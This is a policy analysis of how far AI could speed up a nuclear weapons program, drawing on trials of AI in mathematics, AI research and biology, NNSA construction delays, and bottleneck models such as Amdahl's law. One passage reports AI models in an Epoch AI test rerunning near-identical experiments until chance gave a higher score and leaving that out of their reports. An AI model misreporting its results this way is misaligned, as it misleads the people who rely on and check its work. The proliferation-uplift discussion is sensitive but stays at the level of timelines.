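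The ten-year figure comes from people who worked on advanced weapons. These had little margin for error because the armed forces wanted more explosive power from smaller and lighter weapons during the Cold War. MacKenzie accepts that the need for judgment is more debatable for simpler weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Ten years is therefore reasonable for a state replacing its designers, but it would greatly overstate the delay for a state that wants only a first weapon.

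This objection doesn't remove the need for hands-on skill. A first program must still make its material and build something that works, and its staff can do that much sooner if they already have related skills. Dennis gives the example of amateur radio, a hobby of almost every technically minded young man in America between the wars. Building their own sets taught them to solder, trace faults and read circuit diagrams, and many improved those skills in graduate school. The Manhattan Project's staff were new to bombs, but many already had experience in the electronics, metallurgy and experimental physics the work required. A country without such people would have more to learn.

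Dennis does not estimate how long the delay lasts. After its early failures, Livermore had its first successful test in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. The Fogbank staff needed about two years. Both had the support of an established weapons industry, so a new program might need longer, though it could do some of the learning while building its plants.

His claim that missing skill won't stop a program also has conditions. He writes that a state is difficult to stop if it has money, time and a civil nuclear power program and makes weapons a priority, and he cites North Korea. Libya lacked most of these, and its lack of skill may have helped to stop its program rather than just slow it.

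Delay can also end a program indirectly. If China's bomb had taken longer, the Cultural Revolution might have ended the program. Dennis values the time that learning takes because it gives other governments a chance to use diplomacy or economic pressure. If learning was a program's bottleneck and AI shortened it by a few years, the program might finish before such pressure could stop it.

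## Trials of AI assistance in science and skilled work

No public trial has measured how much AI helps people working on nuclear weapons. AI developers test their models' nuclear knowledge, but a knowledgeable model may not help its users achieve much. The evidence on what AI systems and their users achieve comes from other fields, mainly mathematics, AI research and biology. Most of it concerns theoretical insight or engineering know-how, and almost none concerns materials production or organization, so applying it to a weapons program involves a good deal of guesswork.

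### New theory in 88 hours

AI systems now produce new theory at the highest level. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model settled whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's statement, reprinted by Human Progress. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the result is that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach a point in finite time where the equations no longer have a smooth solution. OpenAI also produced a version of the proof in Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

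Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken one agent about a century. OpenAI saved calendar time by dividing up the work, much as General Groves saved time by building his factories in parallel, but OpenAI needed only computers.

The problem suited AI unusually well because mathematics needs no experiments and a computer can check the answer. The physicists of 1939 still had experiments to do, so even 10,000 theorists working nonstop would have had to wait for results from the cyclotron. Later programs could find most of the theory in a library, so a program starting today has the least time left to save on theory, where AI is strongest.

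### Research without a fixed target

Most research and engineering problems are less clearly defined than a mathematical conjecture. Someone has to decide what to try, when to give up on it and whether the result is good enough.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment. The study took the main research questions from two unpublished papers about AI, so the agents could not have memorized the answers or looked them up. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors for its experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on these questions, and they reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models,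 helped set up one of the two tests and graded the result.

The agents did almost all the engineering on their own. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven study collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the agents never rated their papers good enough to accept, but they added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget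 unspent.

The sample was very small, at only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Team members acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in the debate about AI progress could have influenced the study. They released the reviews and many of the records so that others could check.

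Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test with a numerical score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better method for training AI. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

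Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score, and their reports barely mentioned the repetition or left it out. Epoch's staff could catch this by reading the records and checking the results. If a weapons program took similarly misleading advice about a factory, it might learn of the mistake only after building the wrong thing. The program would need experts to check the AI's work, but the countries that would seem to gain most from an AI adviser have the fewest experts.

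Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. They did better but still fell short of the published result. Knowing about the method was not enough to make it work, even for a task done entirely on computers.

Laboratory science requires similar judgment about which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tests built from the records of real biology laboratories. Each test gave an AI agent everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and asked it to choose the next step. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. They were good at interpreting past experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. A company wrote the benchmark, and the agents were graded against what one laboratory actually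 did, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. The best evidence on this question is becoming harder to see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative to avoid helping its competitors.

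### Where scientists now wait

If AI speeds up thinking but not testing, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues found signs of this in *AI in Science* (2026), which surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and studied about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu, adds that nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

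A backlog can grow without any gain in speed. In a made-up example, a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test all ten. AI raises the number of ideas to fifteen, but the laboratory can still test only ten, so the queue grows by five ideas a month and the number of completed tests stays the same. The laboratory might still make discoveries sooner if AI helped it choose the best ten ideas. A backlog is therefore good evidence that the delay has moved, but it can't show that AI has failed to help.

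Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are moving toward physical experiments and checking. Scientists reported spending a lot of time verifying AI output. Hall makes the same point in a news report on the study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI systems, so the time savings should be treated with caution, but the finding about bottlenecks does not obviously serve Google's interests.

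Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. If projects got shorter by the same fraction, a six-year research project would take about five years. The growing backlogs suggest that much of the time saved doesn't shorten projects.

The estimated saving may be wrong, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. The models have improved a great deal since then, but a survey still can't replace a comparison with people working without AI.

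Usage records give a similar picture of which tasks AI helps with. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions found that scientists use AI most where it already works well, and less on the problems they consider hardest. In both studies, companies analyzed the use of their own products, and chat records contain little information about the work scientists do away from the computer.

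Los Alamos was in a similar position when it had finished designing its uranium bomb and was waiting for the uranium. Civilian scientists mostly wait for experiments rather than factories, so the survey is only a loose guide to how large the effect would be in a weapons program.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best test of whether AI can teach hands-on skills comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organization Active Site. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody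 taught either group how to do the tasks, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

The models ran without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous answers, so filtering can't explain the outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial was compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or having more than doubled it.

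Hong and colleagues therefore looked at partial progress too. In the task with the clearest difference, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favor would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across four tasks. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 86 percent probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

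The trial offers only a little evidence about speed. In one task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average over the eight weeks. The researchers found no clear difference in speed on the other tasks or on the three core tasks combined. Since participants worked on several tasks at once, the six-day difference may partly reflect how they divided their attention.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People learning manual work apparently still wanted to watch someone do it, which fits Polanyi's view that a written explanation leaves something out.

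AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. Four of the sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three of them.

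| Work | Source | With AI ÷ without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology tasks | Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, combined estimate | Hong and colleagues | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The rows measure different things, since answering a question correctly is easier than completing weeks of laboratory work. But the gap between them is consistent with AI supplying explicit knowledge well and tacit knowledge badly. It also resembles the gap between producing a credible weapon design on paper, as the Nth Country physicists did, and building the weapon.

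A later analysis casts doubt on part of that explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND to re-examine the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks. They studied one task in which participants had to make certain choices on paper before starting the practical work. In the original results, 56 people in the AI group made the right choices but only 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded, which seemed to show a severe lack of hands-on skill.

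The notebooks showed that only 29 people had acted on the right choices. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. The success rate in the practical work could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Sixty people in the AI group reached this step. If better advice had led all of them to start the practical work with the right choices, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Even so, it suggests that good advice could have roughly doubled the success rate, while more than half of the participants would still have failed for other reasons.

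Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher on their own than with a novice using them, another sign that the novices did not get all they could from the models. This suggests that more experienced users might benefit more. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making this comparison in every such study.

Most of the evidence so far on AI and manual skill comes from one summer's trial, because the other published trials of hands-on work are small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one that Los Alamos funded, using earlier OpenAI models. Hong and colleagues say that earlier laboratory studies, including this one, were brief or involved ten people or fewer.

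### How quickly the results date

The Active Site participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. The reanalysis of the participants' conversations appeared more than fourteen months after the last session, and some of the faults it identified had already disappeared by then.

For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one programming task. Because both groups had AI, it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

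AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work, though from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often they can complete real freelance projects, such as architecture and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. An AI system that outperforms every mathematician on one problem can therefore still do worse than an ordinary employee on office tasks.

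A finding that AI helps usually stays valid longer than a failure to find a benefit, because models improve. If AI helped novices answer biology questions in 2025, a better model will probably help them at least as much, but the failure to find a clear benefit in the laboratory could be out of date with the next release. The combined estimate of 1.4 is therefore best read as a rough figure for 2025, and today's would probably be higher.

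Developers can correct a model's wrong advice within months, but a better model has a much less direct effect on manual skill, equipment delivery times or how long a process takes to run. As the advice improves, these factors should account for a growing share of the remaining failures and delays.

Trials may also become harder to run as people come to depend on AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its programming study, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks its new estimate of the benefit is too low.

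### From a bench to an industrial plant

Active Site tested only one part of what a program has to do. It provided a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, a timetable and people to run the study, so the participants did not have to produce materials or organize the work. Even a large improvement in their results would not show that AI can shorten those tasks.

The participants also worked alone, whereas a plant depends on thousands of people doing different jobs. Many of them may soon leave, as they did at Hanford. An AI system might help each new recruit learn faster, but the plant still could not start until all its parts worked together. No trial has tested AI with a group of that size.

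Mistakes cause longer delays in a plant than at a lab bench, which could make AI advice either less or more useful there. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts, and a person at a bench can try again fairly soon. At Oak Ridge, faulty equipment held up one uranium plant for months. An engineer could not have tried ten pieces of AI advice in that time to find the right one. But good advice that prevented one serious mistake could save months, far more than the six days in the biology trial. The value of the advice would depend on whether it was right the first time, and the studies of AI research give little reason to assume that it would be.

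There is also less public information about weapons production than about biology. Biologists publish their methods and film themselves at work, and AI models have been trained on that record. Weapons programs kept their industrial know-how secret, so a model trained on public sources would have less information about their plants than about a university laboratory, and its users would find it harder to tell when its answers were guesses.

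Finally, a government would staff its program with trained engineers rather than undergraduates. Engineers could use AI more effectively than the novices did, because they ask better questions and notice more of the errors in the answers. But they also need it less, because they can already do much of the work. The novices' fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks came partly from how little they knew at the start, so it is a poor estimate of what a national laboratory would gain.

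A closer comparison would be a trial in which several teams of experienced engineers set up an unfamiliar but harmless industrial process, with half the teams using AI. The trial would measure how many months each team took to get the process running reliably. It would cost far more than Active Site's trial, and the AI models being tested might be outdated before it ended.

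## AI in nuclear weapons laboratories, and the production delays that remain

The American nuclear weapons program is a rough substitute for an industrial trial of AI because it has eighty years of theory and records, trained designers, some of the world's fastest computers and, since 2025, a leading AI model on a classified network. Its new factories are still late, and government auditors publish the reasons. Given how much knowledge the program has, a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the delays.

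### What the laboratories say about AI

In January 2025, Los Alamos announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to OpenAI, Los Alamos would share the model with Livermore and Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory. By late August, Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The announced purposes included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, said the agency was also using AI to analyze data, plan experiments and run its facilities better.

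The boldest claim about time came from Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI, which had provided the model. During a visit to Los Alamos, he said that in science "what once took years could happen in months". His prediction was about science in general. Los Alamos counted hundreds of uses for OpenAI's models across the national laboratories but gave no figure for the time saved on any of them.

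On November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI, under the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. In response, NNSA asked companies for ideas and listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its aims. In slides for an industry workshop, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) listed more modest aims, including the safety and reliability of existing weapons.

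The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 problems. Several concern the arsenal and, judging by their titles, aim for faster production and less red tape. The list's clearest target for construction is in civil nuclear power, where the department wants AI to make schedules at least twice as fast. The department does not yet claim to have met that target anywhere. More than 15 agencies drew up a later list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which adds weapons design.

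Much of this work was only starting by the summer of 2026. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that the two laboratories would lead 13 projects in the $5 billion program, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. NNSA also planned to do its own research on AI infrastructure that it would share with the rest of the department, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026).

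Critics disagree about what Genesis is for. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* contrasts the department's talk of scientific discovery with the weapons work among its first challenges. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which "had one goal, not 26", and asks for measurable targets. Nobody can tell whether AI has shortened a project unless the government publishes how long the project would have taken without it.

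Buying AI also takes time. Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, told an industry audience that the government could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years, according to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*. On a seven-year cycle, the purchase of a system arriving in 2026 would have begun in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. But Los Alamos had o3 running seven months after announcing its agreement, so the agency can move quickly when it installs software on a computer it already owns.

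### Factories that take decades

New buildings take the agency much longer. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reviewed 28 NNSA construction projects that will cost more than $30 billion in total. For the projects with approved budgets and schedules, combined overruns grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays grew from 9 years to 30. The 30 years is the sum of delays on projects that run at the same time, and the longest individual delay is about six years.

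The table gives the main changes. Most figures come from GAO, but the newest Savannah River budget comes from ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026), and the original Los Alamos date from Defense Daily's *NNSA Officially Approves Los Alamos to Make ICBM Pits Starting in 2026*.

| Project | Earlier plan | Latest plan | Stated causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, main building, Tennessee | $4.7 billion | $7.5 billion, about six years later | poor forecasting, constant replanning, late deliveries |
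| Savannah River plutonium plant, main building, South Carolina | $6.9 to $11.1 billion | $23.5 billion, finished in 2035 | design changes, too few design engineers, contractor missing targets |
| Lithium Processing Facility, Tennessee | $0.9 to $1.5 billion | over $6 billion, about six years later | inadequate early design, flawed assumptions |
| Plutonium core production at Los Alamos, New Mexico | 30 a year in 2026 | 30 a year by December 2028 | competing priorities, trouble obtaining equipment |

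In 2004, NNSA began planning to replace its old uranium buildings at Oak Ridge, and it expects the new plant to be fully operational in 2034, according to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). Until then it will keep using a building from 1945. Without the six-year overrun, the plant would still have taken about 24 years. During World War II, General Groves's builders at Oak Ridge took about 19 months from starting to acquire the land to running the first four units of a uranium plant together.

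Those two plants did different jobs, and Groves had a huge workforce, first claim on the country's materials, and no modern safety codes to follow. But the science, new in 1943, is now familiar, so a lack of theoretical insight can't explain the extra decades.

NNSA mostly blames poor management in its documents. According to GAO's summary of them, the contractor at Oak Ridge forecast costs and dates badly and changed its plans so often that nobody could tell how the work was going. It also left incentives and penalties out of important subcontracts, and the subcontractors then delivered late. GAO has listed the Department of Energy's management of contractors as a high-risk area since 1990.

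Some of the budget growth at Savannah River came from NNSA moving work from three other projects into the main building. The new budget is still roughly half the cost of the Manhattan Project, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts at under $50 billion. The September 2035 completion date was the latest in NNSA's original range, and officials warned GAO that it might slip further.

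A cost overrun on one project can delay another. In 2024 it emerged that a smaller project at Oak Ridge would run short of money in 2026 and 2027 because other projects there had overspent. NNSA put it on hold in May 2025 and does not plan to set a budget and schedule for it until 2028. Money is therefore a constraint even though the agency has a large budget. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027, up from $24.2 billion the year before.

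One remedy has been to give large projects their own lines in NNSA's contracts, which makes them easier to monitor. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in September 2026, found that only five of 21 projects had their own lines. Two of the five are at the Uranium Processing Facility and two at the Savannah River plant, so closer monitoring has evidently not been enough.

### Plutonium production and the 2028 target

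The laboratories kept their analytical skills after the Cold War, but the country gave up much of its production. Rocky Flats, which made plutonium cores on a large scale, closed in 1989. Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* notes that Los Alamos made 31 cores for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, argues that the government reshaped the weapons complex to look after existing weapons rather than renewing it for large-scale production. One result was the loss of know-how behind the Fogbank delay.

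Congress required NNSA in 2019 to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year, and the agency aimed to get there as close to 2030 as possible. Los Alamos was to make 30 a year and Savannah River the other 50. But Savannah River's plant will not be ready before 2035, and in April 2026 the Energy Secretary testified that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to ExchangeMonitor's *EnergySec* (2026).

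The official targets have since become more ambitious. In a February 2026 memo, David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programs, called for Los Alamos to reach 60 cores a year by the end of 2028 (Liang 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). In August, Williams said production was moving "sooner and at significantly higher rates than previously believed possible" and gave a target of 100 cores by December 2028. *Williams* (Salem 2026) reports that Williams credited Beck's management reforms but did not say which reforms had helped, how many cores had been finished or what the current production rates were.

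Salem's account of the speech does not mention AI. Williams's agency promotes Genesis, so he had a reason to credit AI if it had sped up production. The omission is only slight evidence that it had no such effect, since Williams may have mentioned AI in parts of the speech that Salem left out. The claim that production accelerated comes from the official responsible for accelerating it. As of April 2026, GAO was still waiting for NNSA's full cost estimate for restoring plutonium core production. NNSA had once expected to finish that estimate in September 2025.

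NNSA does sometimes finish early. NNSA (2026) announced in September 2026 that Oak Ridge had completed a set of components for the B61-13, a new version of an existing bomb, seven months ahead of schedule. Hoagland had earlier testified for the agency to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the first of these bombs would be ready almost a year early because NNSA could use existing B61 production lines. Projects that require NNSA to build a plant can run years late, even though the agency has the same access to computers and AI.

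### Would better analysis have saved time?

GAO's figures stop in June 2025, two months before o3 was running on Venado and five months before Genesis began. All the delays it recorded came before the laboratories had o3 on their classified network, so we cannot conclude from them that such help failed. We have to judge how much AI might have helped from the kinds of problem that caused the delays. GAO reviews these projects about every two years, and its next report should be the first to cover a period when the laboratories had these tools.

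Some of the stated causes of delay were problems with analysis and design. Contractors made poor forecasts and relied on flawed assumptions, and Savannah River could not hire enough design engineers. AI is much more useful for this kind of office work than on a building site, so it could give some help on a late construction project.

Savannah River's schedule gives a rough estimate of how much time AI could have saved by speeding up design. In June 2025, NNSA expected the design of the main building to pass its final review in September 2026, 15 months later, and the building to be complete in September 2035, 123 months later. If AI had finished the design instantly and everything after it had taken as long as planned, the project would have ended 15 months sooner, saving about 12 percent of the remaining time. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because NNSA had already arranged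 to start some construction before the design was complete.

The estimate leaves out later mistakes that a better design could have prevented. At the Lithium Processing Facility, officials partly blame an inadequate early design for a delay of about six years. Good advice at the start might have saved more time there than faster design work could save at Savannah River, but NNSA would have had to recognize the advice as good and act on it. At Oak Ridge, the contractor's constant replanning hid how badly the work was going, and better forecasts are of little use to managers who don't receive honest progress reports.

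AI could do less about late deliveries and budgets that other projects had already spent. Most of the delays in the table probably came from organization and materials production, but GAO does not divide the months between causes, so nobody can calculate the share that better analysis would have removed. Robots might eventually speed up the physical work, but that is separate from access to expert advice.

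### How a first program would differ

A new program would not have to meet American standards for reliability, worker safety and environmental review, so the American delays could greatly exaggerate how long it would take. Another large difference between the two programs has the opposite effect.

A new program would also lack most of what NNSA already has, including experienced staff, established suppliers, a stock of fissile material and older buildings to use until new ones are ready, so its delays could be longer than the American ones. In a country like Libya, these shortages would probably slow the work more than looser standards would speed it up. An industrialized country with a capable civil service might well build faster than NNSA does.

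The American government can also tolerate delays. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) describes a 2025 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, which found that the plutonium in American weapons is aging slowly and poses no imminent risk to them. In 2006 the same group had concluded that most plutonium cores would last at least 100 years, and the current ones are about 37 to 48 years old. Spaulding and Asplund oppose the production plan, so they have a reason to stress these findings, but the government's own advisers produced the study. A state that felt threatened and had no weapons would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

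Hurrying can itself cause delays. Spaulding and Asplund write that a near-accident at Los Alamos in 2011 led to a shutdown of its plutonium facility for several years. They accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to meet its new targets. However good the laboratory's AI was, another such shutdown would make the 2028 goal impossible to meet.

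## Theory: what faster thinking does to a project limited by physical work

Several problems delayed the American weapons factories at once, so help with any one of them could have removed only part of the delay. Computer scientists have a formula for how large that part can be. If a share p of a project's time goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

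1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies it to AI agents. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero, so the factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however good the agents are.

### An invented ten-year program

Suppose a program needs one year of theory, two of engineering, five of materials production and two of organization, one after another. These numbers are invented. If AI makes theory and engineering ten times faster, it speeds up three of the ten years, so p is 0.3 and s is 10. The divisor is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, and the program finishes in 7.3 years.

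| Change to the invented program | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Theory and engineering twice as fast | 8.5 |
| Theory and engineering ten times as fast | 7.3 |
| Theory and engineering instant | 7 |
| Only materials production twice as fast | 7.5 |
| Everything ten times as fast | 1 |

Even with instant theory and engineering, the program takes seven years. Most of the possible saving comes from the first increases in speed. Doubling the speed of theory and engineering saves a year and a half, while going from ten times as fast to a hundred times saves only about three more months. A large improvement in AI models could therefore make little difference to the finishing date. Doubling the speed of materials production would save almost as much time as making theory and engineering ten times faster.

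AI saves even less time if the steps overlap, because p includes only time on the critical path. If theory and engineering both fit inside the five years of materials production, the program takes seven years with or without AI. No real program can overlap its steps that completely, because builders need some theory before they can plan a plant. But AI can save less time in a program that is already well scheduled.

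Faster thinking can still change what a program produces. Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, is based on the observation that people with faster machines often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. A weapons program could use its spare thinking time to compare more options or attempt something more ambitious, and so finish on the same date with a better result.

### When fewer failures matter more than speed

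Amdahl's formula assumes that every step works the first time. Suppose instead that materials production in the invented program has an even chance of failing, and that each failed attempt takes the full five years. Production would then take two attempts on average, and the whole program would average 15 years. Making theory and engineering ten times faster would bring that average down to 12.3 years. Advice that raised the chance of success on each attempt from 50 to 80 percent would bring it down to 11.25 years, even if no step went faster. The example exaggerates the effect, because builders rarely lose everything when something goes wrong. But a flawed early design helped delay the American lithium plant by about six years.

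The chances of failure also compound across steps. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) presents an economic model of this effect. Its name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and was destroyed because one type, a rubber seal, failed in the cold. In the model, a product keeps its full value only if workers complete every task properly, so the success rates multiply. If a process has 20 tasks and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds 36 percent of the time. Raising the success rate of each task to 99 percent raises that of the whole process to 82 percent.

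The same arithmetic applies to the four kinds of work. If a program has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right, its chance of producing a weapon is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. Help with theory and engineering could raise that to at most 49 percent, by making success in both certain.

Kremer's model also implies that help with one kind of work benefits a program more if it does the other kinds well. Suppose AI raises the chance of success in engineering from 70 to 90 percent. In a program with a 90 percent chance at each of the other three kinds of work, the overall chance rises from 51 to 66 percent. In a program with only a 50 percent chance at each, it rises from 9 to 11 percent. A country like Libya would therefore gain much less from the same AI help than a country with working institutions.

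A firm in Kremer's model also can't make up for poor work by hiring more people to do it, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Thousands of AI agents can try different ideas in mathematics and keep the one that works, because a computer can check the answer. But when nobody can check an answer until the plant is running, thousands of agents that share a blind spot may be no better than one.

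His model assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent. But a leader of the kind Hymans blames for failed programs, one who promotes flatterers, can cause mistakes in every task at once, so better management could improve the odds by more than the multiplication suggests.

AI might also improve steps that it doesn't perform. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If AI took over the paperwork in a program with few experienced engineers, for example, those engineers could spend more hours in the plant. Amdahl's formula leaves out this benefit because it holds the other steps constant.

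### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists use similar reasoning to estimate how much AI will speed up economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call a task a weak link if production can't do without it. In the simplest version of their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

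The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which means that even if every task but one had infinite output, the total could be no larger than that one task's output.

Amdahl's law is the special case of this model in which σ is 0.5. Then r is −1, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Each Y is the speed of one step, so a five-year step has a speed of one-fifth per year. The invented program's overall speed is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 5 + 2), or one-tenth of a program per year, so it takes the original ten years. As σ approaches zero, the overall speed approaches that of the slowest step, which is the case where all the steps run side by side and materials production sets the finish date.

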